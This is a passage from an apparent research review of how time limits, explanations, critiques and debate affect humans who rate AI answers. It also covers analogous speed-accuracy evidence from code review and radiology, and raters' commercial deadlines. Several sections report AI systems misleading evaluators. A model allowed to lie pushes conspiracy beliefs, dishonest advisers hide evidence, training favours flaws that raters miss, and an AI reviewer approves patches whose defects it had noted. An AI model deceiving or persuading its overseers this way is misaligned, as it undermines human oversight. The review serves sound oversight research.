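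People may also resist these designs. Participants rated them as more complex than the ordinary ones, and those who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. The evidence of outright dislike is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. Average ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system were only slightly lower with the think-first designs, and neither difference was significant.

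When the AI was wrong, the think-first designs significantly helped people who enjoy demanding thought choose both the right ingredient and the right replacement (from 2% correct to 11%). Other people improved from 3% to about 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. They failed most clearly among people who don't enjoy demanding thought.

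In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues split hurried participants by how often they had followed faulty advice. On hard puzzles, the more reliant half scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. The other half did about as well either way, but took longer when they had to answer first. People who over-relied more in the first ten minutes also tended to do so in the second ten. A company could therefore use a few items with known answers to find the people who accept too much advice, and slow down only them.

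### When accepting more advice does no harm

Time pressure can increase reliance on AI without reducing accuracy if the AI is usually right. Suppose time pressure raises a person's acceptance of right answers from 90% to 93% and of wrong answers from 40% to 60%. The next table applies the formula from *Deciding Fast and Slow* to these invented figures.

| Share of AI answers that are right | Accuracy, unhurried | Accuracy, hurried |
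|---|---|---|
| 70% | 81.0% | 77.1% |
| 87% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| 95% | 88.5% | 90.4% |

If the AI is right 95% of the time, the hurried person is more accurate despite accepting 50% more wrong answers. The break-even point, where hurried and unhurried people are equally accurate, is an AI that is right about 87% of the time. That figure depends on how much hurrying raises acceptance of right answers, the outcome these experiments report least often.

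Hurrying may then be reasonable for a doctor or programmer who only needs a good final answer, but it is a worse choice for a rater, whose job is to find the wrong answers. In the same example, the gap between the approval rates for right and wrong answers falls from 50 points to 33, which would weaken RLHF's reward for being correct even where hurrying raised the rater's accuracy.

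## Experiments that gave evaluators evidence or critiques instead of minutes

In the diffusion model, extra minutes let a rater gather more evidence, while new information changes which answer the evidence favors. Several experiments have given people passages from a source, an AI's explanation, a list of possible flaws or a debate. This help might remove errors that more time would also have removed, or errors that would have remained no matter how much time the rater had. It might also add errors, because an AI that helps check an answer can be as persuasive and wrong as the AI that wrote it.

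### Passages or an explanation

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 crowd workers judge claims that other people had written to be hard to check. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them true, with no time limit. One group saw only the claims. A second group also saw ten Wikipedia passages for each claim, a third saw a short explanation and verdict that ChatGPT wrote from those passages, and a fourth saw both. A fifth group saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false.

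ChatGPT's ordinary verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how accurate people were when the verdict was right and when it was wrong. The overall figures marked "about" are estimates from the other two columns.

| Help | Accuracy overall | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
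| Passages and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | about 69% | 73% | 56% |

People took 2.5 minutes per claim with passages, 2.7 minutes with passages and an explanation, and 1.0 minute with an explanation alone. Replacing the passages with an explanation therefore saved a minute and a half per claim without reducing overall accuracy. But people accepted 65% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts, and would have been more accurate overall (78%) if they had accepted every verdict.

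For RLHF, the important figure is how much more often people approve right answers than wrong ones. People given only an explanation agreed with ChatGPT 87% of the time when it was right and 65% when it was wrong, a gap of 22 points. People given passages never saw ChatGPT's verdict, but they reached the same conclusion 79% of the time when it was right and 46% when it was wrong, a gap of 33 points.

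More effort would probably have prevented some of the mistakes people made with passages. Ten passages came to about 1,900 words, which takes seven or eight minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so most people must have skimmed. For 18.5% of the claims, though, the passages lacked some of the necessary evidence, which rereading could not have supplied.

Time and accuracy were almost uncorrelated across the whole experiment (0.10). Among people who saw only an explanation, the correlation was −0.54, meaning slower people tended to be less accurate, possibly because they were struggling. Si and colleagues call this correlation weak, but it is fairly large.

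People who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT labeled as false the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave his place of death as Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial place as the Bronx. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, and better models make fewer such errors. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, RLHF removed a similar kind of inconsistency from the reading model's arguments.

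Seeing both sides made people more skeptical of ChatGPT whether it was right or wrong. They often chose whichever side sounded more convincing, which is little help when both sound confident. For example, one claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. The explanation in favor repeated this, and the one against put him fifth, which is correct. Someone who doesn't follow baseball and can't see the source has no good way to choose between them.

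### Checking an AI's answers against an article

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of help for people checking an AI's answers about a document. An AI had read three articles on wildlife conservation and filled in five fields for each, such as the study's location and main finding. The researchers replaced about 30% of these answers with plausible wrong ones. They had 162 people mark each answer right or wrong, using the full article as a PDF, the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, or an AI's explanation.

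The next table gives the results. The last two rows are estimates, calculated from overall accuracy and acceptance by assuming that exactly 70% of answers were right.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Share of all answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
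| Wrong answers accepted | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but people with an explanation were far worse at catching wrong answers. They were just as confident as the others and had more trust in the AI that had written the answers.

By these estimates, the explanations changed response bias much more than discrimination. *d′* was between 1.8 and 2.0 in all three groups, while *c* was −0.35 with the full article and −1.16 with the explanation, a strong lean towards approval. Stricter instructions might therefore help. However, some explanations of wrong answers pointed out the error, so these group averages may combine people who were warned with people who were misled.

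The design also made the explanations less likely to help. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had prompted that AI to justify the answer, right or wrong. The 60% figure therefore shows what happens when people mistake an advocate for a checker. An AI that tried to find errors would presumably do less harm.

People given three paragraphs took about 13 seconds less than people given the full article and were, if anything, less likely to accept wrong answers. But they also rejected more right answers, perhaps because they took missing support as a sign of error. This seems to have mattered most for answers that drew on several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to an animal. On those answers, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with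 paragraphs, but that difference could have been due to chance.

### Persuasive wording and time-consuming advice

Passages give people facts they didn't have, but the explanations in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) gave participants almost none, because they could already see the details behind each AI prediction. The 320 participants predicted whether students would pass a class or whether people earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Three-quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

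None of the explanations significantly changed people's accuracy. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone (*p* = 0.03). The increase was borderline significant with the persuasive style and not significant with the extreme one, whose exaggerated and manipulative language may have put people off. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which explains why accuracy didn't improve.

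People who saw the extremely persuasive explanations took the longest to answer, though times in that group varied widely. The timer started only after the whole explanation had appeared word by word, so the measured times exclude much of the reading. The extra time did not make their answers more accurate, and they may have spent it trying to discount the exaggeration.

In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) tested whether advice that makes people think is worth the time it takes. They had 98 people judge 40 claims from the same collection that Si and colleagues used. People gave a first answer and could then ask for advice in one of eight styles, which they did 77% of the time. Accuracy rose from 56% before advice to 72% after it.

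Advice that set out the facts step by step raised accuracy by 22 points and took 12 seconds longer than a plain statement of the evidence. Advice phrased as questions took 18 seconds longer than the plain statement and did not improve accuracy. For example, the advice for the claim that Phil Knight founded ASICS was to ask how Nike and ASICS are connected, which helps only people who already know that Knight co-founded Nike.

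Even advice containing deliberate absurdities, such as the claim that noble gases maintain a "high-class stature", raised accuracy by 18 points, presumably because it still included the real facts. Confidence rose with every style, including the questions. These comparisons are tentative because each style was tested on a different five claims, so a style may have done well only because its claims were easier to settle.

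### Critiques of summaries and code

An AI can also list possible flaws in an answer and leave the verdict to the rater. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to do this for summaries that answer a question about a text. In one example, a summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should mention the kingdom is in a video game.

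The researchers then asked people to write down every flaw they could find in summaries of longer texts. They set no time limit and told people to take long enough that they would cover every possible criticism at least 90% of the time. Some people also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could use, edit or ignore. Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading, and the writers of those summaries had recorded the flaw they planted in each.

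People found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it, and took about as long either way. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 73% of the criticisms made without help to be valid, compared with 71% of those made with help. But people made more criticisms with help, so invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, and valid ones from 0.62 to 0.96.

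This is some of the best evidence that information can remove errors that extra time doesn't, since people without help could work as long as they liked. They may have stopped too early, though, so it isn't proof. Even with help, people missed more than half of the planted flaws.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, describe each bug, and then rank several critiques of the altered code. Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, they could easily tell which critiques had caught them. The researchers used these rankings to train a critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF.

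Other contractors from the same pool, with a median of five years' experience in Python, reviewed code without help. They could run it and look things up, and they took a median of about 50 minutes per example. CriticGPT still caught far more of the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues attributed most of the difference to three causes, in order of importance: people made fewer comments, they sometimes didn't know the relevant software library, and some bugs were hard to find. The smaller number of comments suggests that some errors were effort-limited even after 50 minutes. Some errors from not knowing a library may have been effort-limited too, since reviewers could have read its manual.

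Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. They also reported more false bugs and trivial complaints, though fewer than CriticGPT did by itself. A critic that lists more problems catches more real bugs but also reports more false ones, and the researchers don't know which balance is best for training.

They also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called "flawless", most of it not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison makes the critic look somewhat better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.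 Even so, the first raters had clearly approved some seriously flawed answers.

### Two advocates or one adviser

In a debate, two people defend different answers to a question and can point out each other's mistakes. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debates on hard questions from QuALITY. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, could read the story each question was about, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software had checked against the text. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single adviser, who had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer.

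Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultation (*p* = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultations. The judges had no time limit, but their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 points for each extra round. A well-calibrated judge who was 80% sure would therefore benefit from another round only if it raised that to about 82.5%.

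Judges made mistakes for different reasons in debates and consultations. In 38% of the wrong decisions after debates, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round. More care or another round might have prevented many of these mistakes. In 52% of the wrong decisions after consultations, a dishonest adviser had kept the key evidence from the judge. More questions sometimes drew it out, but a judge can't rely on that when the adviser is trying to hide it.

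In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and two answers, 78% with a single AI adviser, and 88% with a debate. The debate transcripts had at most 900 words, which takes less than four minutes to read, compared with about 20 minutes for a typical story. In practice, judges spent over 1,000 hours on 6,476 judgments, or more than nine minutes each on average.

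Judges did no better when they could question the debaters than when they only read a finished debate. Their confidence helped predict whether they were right. After reading a debate, they were at least 75% sure of their answer on 65% of questions, and they got 94% of those right. This implies that they were right on about 77% of the remaining questions, which a company could send to somebody with time to read the whole story.

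AI judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found a similar difference in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, where they trained models to persuade an AI judge. Training models to debate raised the judge's accuracy by four points, but training them as single advisers brought no such gain. Showing the judge separate arguments for both answers, without rebuttals, closed most of the gap between debate and a single adviser, so much of debate's advantage may come from the judge seeing both cases.

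Quotations seem to matter as well. In the time-limited experiments by Parrish and colleagues, excerpts from the story raised accuracy, but arguments did not raise it further. Khan and colleagues say their results depend on verified quotations, because a dishonest debater could otherwise make up a different story. Two-sided explanations without sources helped Si and colleagues' participants no more than passages did, which fits the idea that quotations matter.

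Judges are less accurate after debates on questions where people already have opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that human judges were right 70.1% of the time after debates on controversial factual claims, compared with the 88% on science-fiction stories. Every type of judge, human or AI, was still more accurate with debate than with a single adviser.

### Saving effort or raising the ceiling

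The same help can save one rater effort and let another reach higher accuracy. Judges who couldn't open the story would have stayed near 60% accuracy however long they thought about the question, so the debate removed ability-limited errors. A rater who has the story could get about 90% of such questions right by reading it, so a debate mainly saves that rater time.

None of these experiments separated the two effects by giving an unaided group far more time and making sure people used it. Saunders and colleagues came closest, by setting no time limit and asking for thorough work.

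### When the assistant misleads

A single persuasive AI assistant can mislead raters. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative than did people who heard the case against it. A later correction reversed the effect, so people could still change their minds once they had better information.

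The risk that raters will be misled depends partly on how easily they can check what the assistant provides. A programmer can test a critique that names a specific bug by running the code, and software can confirm that a quotation appears in a story. When a fluent paragraph cites no source, raters can check little besides its tone and consistency.

Verified quotations can still mislead when taken out of context, as the one about the Belphins did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. A debate gives the opposing debater a reason to bring up the missing context, but they may not find it. In 46% of the wrong decisions after debates in Michael and colleagues' experiment, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence.

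The debaters were also less deceptive than they could have been. Michael and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a single adviser, and it lied so badly that judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer. Skilled human advisers deceived judges 40% of the time. Khan and colleagues warn that debate might not work with a model inclined to deceive, because their own debaters had been trained to be honest.

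Hiding a story from the judge also creates an unusually simple gap in expertise, because a debater can close it by quoting the story. A non-expert judging a GPQA question may not understand the evidence that would settle it, so two physicists could quote the right equations without helping that person choose between them.

A critique that includes invented bugs can lead raters to reject correct code. If many raters use the same critic, they may all make the same mistake, and the reward model would then learn it. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They measured whether critiques help people find bugs, but assumed that better ratings would produce a better model because testing that directly was too expensive.

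A critic can also mislead by leaving something out. Saunders and colleagues found signs that even their large models could recognize some poor answers without being able to explain what was wrong with them. A hurried rater who sees no serious criticism may approve the answer for that reason.

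## Inspection speed and missed errors in code review and radiology

Few experiments with AI raters measure accuracy at several speeds. Software companies and hospitals have had more reason to study how speed affects accuracy, because missed bugs and tumors are expensive. Radiologists use "false positive" in the opposite sense from research on AI raters, so this section calls an approved flaw a miss and a report of a flaw that isn't there a false alarm.

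### Two hundred lines an hour

Code review means reading a program to find mistakes before anyone relies on it. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analyzed two sets of 371 and 246 programs by developers using the "personal software process", in which programmers review their own work and keep records of it. Review speed significantly affected the share of defects removed, even after Kemerer and Paulk accounted for the developers' ability and other features of the process. At the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less, reviews found nearly two-thirds of design defects and more than half of code defects.

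A developer reviewing 200 lines an hour has 18 seconds per line. At that pace, developers may still have missed close to half of the coding defects, and the share could be higher because the records can't include defects that nobody found. The developers also chose their own speeds. Finding and noting a defect takes time, so some reviews may have been slow because the developers found more defects, rather than the reverse.

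Another widely repeated limit, 500 lines an hour, comes from a study by Smart Bear Software, which sells a code review tool. The study covered 2,500 reviews by 50 Cisco developers who were using that tool, and an article on CMCrossroads summarized the results. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) still recommends staying below the lower limit of 200 lines an hour, and warns that reviewers under time pressure inspect changes hastily.

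### Programmers judging AI-written checks

The best recent evidence on AI-written code is Kaufman and Murali (2026), *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a program's result breaks some rule. Some researchers hope that programmers can check a few AI-written assertions instead of reading a whole AI-written program. This works only if people can tell a correct assertion from an incorrect one.

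In the experiment, 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, each judged about ten assertions with no time limit. They approved 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. These rates show poor discrimination (*d′* of about 0.6) and a lean towards approval (*c* of −0.33). Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

The most deceptive assertion tested a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function should return [1], but the assertion checked for [1, 1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed that it was wrong.

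Programmers who caught a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who approved one took 97. Kaufman and Murali conclude that finding errors takes effort, but the programmers probably spent some of the extra time after spotting the error. In a follow-up, ten other programmers talked through their reasoning. When they judged an assertion wrong, they usually worked through a counterexample, in most of those cases to confirm a problem they already suspected.

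The follow-up gives better evidence that effort mattered. Its ten programmers got 39 of 50 judgments right, or 78%. The main experiment's accuracy rates would have given about 56% on the same five functions with the same mix of right and wrong assertions. Explaining their reasoning aloud may have made the programmers think harder, much as having to justify an answer helped Isler's participants with trick questions. The comparison is only suggestive, because the groups were small and differed in other ways. Seven of the 11 mistakes came from judgments that relied at least partly on intuition.

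Programmers spent about 94 seconds on an assertion with no comment and 115 seconds on one with an accurate explanatory comment, but they were not significantly more accurate with the comment. When a comment left out part of what the assertion required, they were more confident than with no comment and less accurate than with an accurate one.

Reviewers can also spend longer on code without inspecting it more closely. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code that was sometimes labeled as AI-generated. Reviewers looked at the labeled code for longer, by up to 60% for the more complex parts, but their eye movements showed no closer inspection. The researchers didn't measure how many faults the reviewers found.

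### When the work doubles

Employers rarely set a time limit for each review. Instead, they send reviewers more code and leave them to decide how to handle it. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 41% of developers felt pressure to review faster about half the time or more.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its code output with AI. By April 2026 the number of pull requests had roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

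| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers could apparently do only a fixed amount of careful review, and they approved the rest.

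Quality did not visibly suffer, as the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly. But the changes had no gold labels, and He and colleagues warn that reversals miss many defects. After adjusting for size, AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance, but this is calendar time and includes hours when nobody was reading.

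Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests in public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A person took part in reviewing only about 16%. In projects that also had pull requests by people, though, the figures imply that a person took part in reviewing 30% of the AI-written changes and 31% of the human-written ones. People's comments differed more, with about a quarter of those on AI-written changes being instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% of those on human-written changes.

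### Radiologists at double speed

Records from software companies can't separate the effect of speed from the reasons people sped up, but a small 2015 experiment with radiologists did. The researchers measured how long each of five experienced radiologists normally took to report on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. Each then read 12 randomly assigned scans at normal speed and another 12, of similar complexity, twice as fast.

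The radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 cases (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (27%) at double speed, and four of the five did worse at double speed. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.032), but with so few scans the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percentage points. The radiologists had the same training and kind of scan at both speeds, so the additional errors were effort-limited. The misses at normal speed may or may not have been effort-limited.

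Misses alone can't show whether the radiologists saw less or only reported less. In an earlier experiment, 14 radiologists read three batches of 30 images at different speeds and raised fewer false alarms under time pressure. A hurried radiologist may lean towards calling a scan normal, which corresponds to a rater leaning towards approval.

### Busy shifts and self-chosen speed

Larger studies use hospital records. AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors* describes an early analysis of brain and spine scans, in which radiologists read an average of 46.6 scans on shifts with an error and 34.1 on shifts without one. Some of that gap is inevitable, because reading more scans creates more chances to make a mistake.

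Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* by calculating errors per scan. They used 643 errors from one American medical center between 2014 and 2020. According to Radiology Business, the error rate was 226% higher on shifts with 67 to 90 scans than on shifts with 19 or fewer. The researchers searched for the best cut-offs, which tends to exaggerate such differences, and radiologists on the busiest shifts were presumably more tired as well as more rushed.

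AuntMinnie's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume* describes a related comparison of 564 scans with errors and 1,019 without. Longer reading times, rather than shorter ones, went with slightly more errors, and so did busier shifts. Radiologists, like other raters, probably spend longer on difficult cases, which may explain the result for reading time.

People can also speed up without missing more. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied 360 experts who examined mammograms from over a million women in England. The experts, who set their own pace and took breaks when they liked, spent an average of 74 seconds on each woman's images at the start of a session and 55 seconds by the 200th woman. The share of cancers they detected did not fall, while the share of women they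 called back for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because there were fewer false alarms.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues attribute this mainly to a change in response bias, since discrimination stayed about the same. In a Norwegian program with a similar design, false alarms also fell during a session, but cancer detection dropped by about 5% over the first 100 cases. The English result is compatible with the double-speed experiment because experts who choose when to go faster can hurry through clear images and spend longer on doubtful ones, which is much harder when they have to read every image at double speed.

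### Three ways to miss a flaw

Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine recorded radiologists' eye movements as they searched chest X-rays for nodules, small lumps that may be cancer. They sorted the missed nodules by how long the radiologist had looked at them. The table gives their results as reported in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*.

| Type of miss | Where the radiologist looked | Share of misses |
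|---|---|---|
| Search error | Never at the nodule | 30% |
| Recognition error | At the nodule, for less than 0.6 seconds | 25% |
| Decision error | At the nodule, for longer than 0.6 seconds | 45% |

A radiologist makes a recognition error by looking at a nodule without distinguishing it from the background, and a decision error by noticing something but judging it harmless.

The 0.6-second cut-off is crude. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* points out that different abnormalities take different times to recognize, so a single cut-off may put some misses in the wrong group. The proportion of each type of error also varies with the task. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* describes a study of virtual flights through the colon in which people made almost no search errors, and most of their errors were failures to recognize what they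 saw.

A code reviewer can fail in the same three ways. A reviewer who never tries an empty list makes a search error. Many of Wen's programmers made this kind of error when wrong programs passed the tests they wrote. Another reviewer reads the faulty line too quickly to notice the fault. A third sees the problem but approves the code anyway. This third failure is clear in AI reviewers, because they write down the problems they find. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a small Claude model on a high effort setting accepted 28 wrong patches, and 16 of its reviews described the defect. It may have treated the affected behavior as outside the task's requirements.

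### Which misses extra time repairs

Search errors are the easiest to fix with more time, provided the inspector uses it to look somewhere new. Hurrying seems to make inspectors overlook problems more than misjudge them. In *Risk Factors for Perceptual-versus-Interpretative Errors in Diagnostic Neuroradiology*, radiologists who failed to see an abnormality had been reading about 6 cases an hour, compared with 5 for those who saw it but misinterpreted it. This compares two types of error, so it doesn't show how much slower reading would reduce the total number of errors.

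Changing the search method may also prevent search errors. Some radiologists look across each slice of a CT scan before moving to the next, while others keep their eyes on one region and scroll through the slices. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* reports that search errors made up 60% of misses in the first group and 30% in the second.

A longer look can fix a recognition error if the inspector would recognize the flaw after seeing it properly. Decision errors are harder to fix this way, because the inspector has already considered the flaw and dismissed it. In Kundel and Nodine's experiment, if extra time had removed only the search errors, 70% of the misses would have remained, and removing the recognition errors too would have left 45%. Further thought might have corrected some of those, but others would have needed more knowledge, a second opinion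 or a conclusive test.

Inspectors may notice some of the errors they fail to report. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* reports that radiologists looked at 65% of missed nodules for over a second. When researchers showed them where their eyes had lingered and let them look again, performance improved by 16%. The gain could have come from the extra time or from knowing where they had lingered.

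Reading times from a breast screening trial in Oslo are not strong evidence for longer viewing, because a radiologist who finds a tumor has to spend time examining and describing it. Several radiologists independently read the same 3D images. For one type of tumor that only these images revealed, those who found it took a median of 224 seconds in one part of the trial, while those who missed it took 58.5. *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis* also notes that radiologists missed 13 of 28 clearly visible tumors in less than the median time for a healthy woman's images. About half of all healthy women's images take less than the median, so one would expect this result without any unusual haste if the radiologists had treated the tumors like any normal image.

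### Flaws that training has selected

Training on human approval tends to leave the flaws in AI answers that raters miss, whereas tumors and ordinary bugs don't adapt to the people looking for them.

Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, 50 with a flaw that raters catch 90% of the time and 50 with a flaw they catch 40% of the time. Raters catch 65 in total. If training removes each type in proportion to how often raters catch it, 5 wrong answers of the first type and 30 of the second remain. The same raters, working at the same speed, would catch about 47% of these 35 answers.

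Selection could also change how much raters gain from extra time. If raters work in a hurry, training may favor flaws in parts of an answer they don't reach, and slower raters could find many of those. If raters have plenty of time, the surviving flaws are more likely to be ones they would look at and dismiss. A speed-accuracy curve measured on X-rays or ordinary code can't predict either case.

Unlike an AI answer, which usually explains why it is right, an X-ray comes with no argument that it is normal. Radiologists and code reviewers are also mostly specialists in what they inspect. Even with those advantages, doubling a radiologist's speed more than doubled the rate of major misses, so there is little reason to expect a smaller loss among hurried raters of persuasive answers. It is much less certain that slowing these raters down would bring as large a gain, because that depends on how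 many of their misses are decision errors.

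## Time and effort in commercial AI rating work

Companies that train chatbots publish little about how long their raters spend on each answer. The available evidence comes from researchers who reported their raters' times, contractors who described their deadlines to journalists and unions, and websites where the public votes on AI answers.

### Times that researchers have published

The time people take depends heavily on how much they have to look at. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), 15 experts chose between pairs of paintings, with median times of 21 to 28 seconds per pair. The software made them look for at least 10 seconds before answering. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), which tests judgments of AI answers about long videos, workers' median times were 7 to 11 minutes, presumably per pair of answers. PERSONAJUDGE's evaluators took 47 seconds, while GDPval's professionals took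 an hour or more.

The video workers would have needed far longer without help. An AI model found the moments in each video that were relevant to the question, and the software underlined the differences between the two answers. Three workers judged each pair, and 93.0% of their individual choices matched the answer that the researchers intended to be better. Their agreement was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So people can judge claims about very long videos in about ten minutes if something has already found the evidence. If the AI model missed the moment that exposed a mistake, the workers would probably miss it too.

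These times come from research projects. Raters on the private projects that train commercial chatbots may get more time or less.

### Contractors' deadlines

The firmest evidence about commercial deadlines comes from *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), which described documents that Bloomberg had obtained. The documents set deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. Six contract workers said their workload and the complexity of their tasks had grown over the previous year. Some earned as little as $14 an hour, and they judged answers on subjects such as drug doses and state laws without specific expertise in them.

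Wen and colleagues gave their readers the same amount of time, three minutes. At 250 words a minute, a rater would need all of it to read 750 words and would have no time left to check them.

The instructions didn't require much checking either. Raters were to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, and did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check" when judging helpfulness. In one sample answer, the wrong year for Michael Jackson's film *Moonwalker* counted as a minor error. A longer deadline wouldn't stop a rater from approving that answer, because the rater would be following the instructions.

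Google told Bloomberg that it had other ways to improve accuracy and that the ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models". It also said some workers may have been rating tone or presentation instead of accuracy. One worker, Ed Stackhouse, said an automated system flagged people for taking too long. Google disputed this and said Stackhouse's employer, Appen, handled performance reviews. Appen did not respond, and Accenture, another contractor, declined to discuss its clients.

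More recent evidence about deadlines comes mostly from workers themselves. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report that the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) produced with TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 American data workers and interviews with 15. Of those surveyed, 69% had to meet "average estimated times" for their tasks, and more than half of that group said the times were often too short to do the work accurately. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because of the time targets, and 33% did so frequently every week.

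Skipping a task may protect accuracy if the task goes to someone with more time. If it goes to another rater with the same target, the answers that take longest to check will tend to end up with the raters most willing to guess.

Some workers said they earned nothing for going over the target time. A worker at the contractor Telus told the Communications Workers of America that they had five minutes to check a video that could last three hours, and were paid for only five minutes even if the check took ten. At $14 an hour, taking ten minutes would cut the worker's effective pay to $7 an hour. A former worker for Outlier, a rating platform owned by Scale AI, said they had five minutes to read, grade and comment on an essay-length text. In the simple model of how long a rater chooses to work, unpaid overtime gives raters a reason to stop at the target time even when they know they haven't finished.

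The survey has limits. The unions represent or hope to organize these workers, the sample is small, and not everyone in it rated chatbot answers. It asked workers whether they had too little time, and nobody compared their ratings with gold labels.

Accounts from 2026 describe similar pressure on better-paid specialists. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, one anonymous communications expert said that a leading AI lab had sharply cut the time for each task and that workers lost their pay if they ran over. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) mentions an investigation by the journalist Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 workers and found that nearly all described growing demands, less time per task and falling pay. Higher advertised rates (up to $180 an hour for American doctors on Outlier) therefore don't guarantee more time.

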